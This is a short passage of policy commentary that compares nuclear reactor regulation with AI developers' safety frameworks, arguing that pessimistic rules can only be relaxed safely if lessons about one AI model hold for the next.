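Reactors change more slowly than AI models. The NRC adopted its realistic rules 14 years after its pessimistic ones, and the experiments from that period still applied to the plants it was regulating. OpenAI went from its first "High" model in cybersecurity to its first "Critical" one in about seven months. AI developers could also start with pessimistic rules and relax them as they learn more, but only if what they learn about one model remains true of the next.
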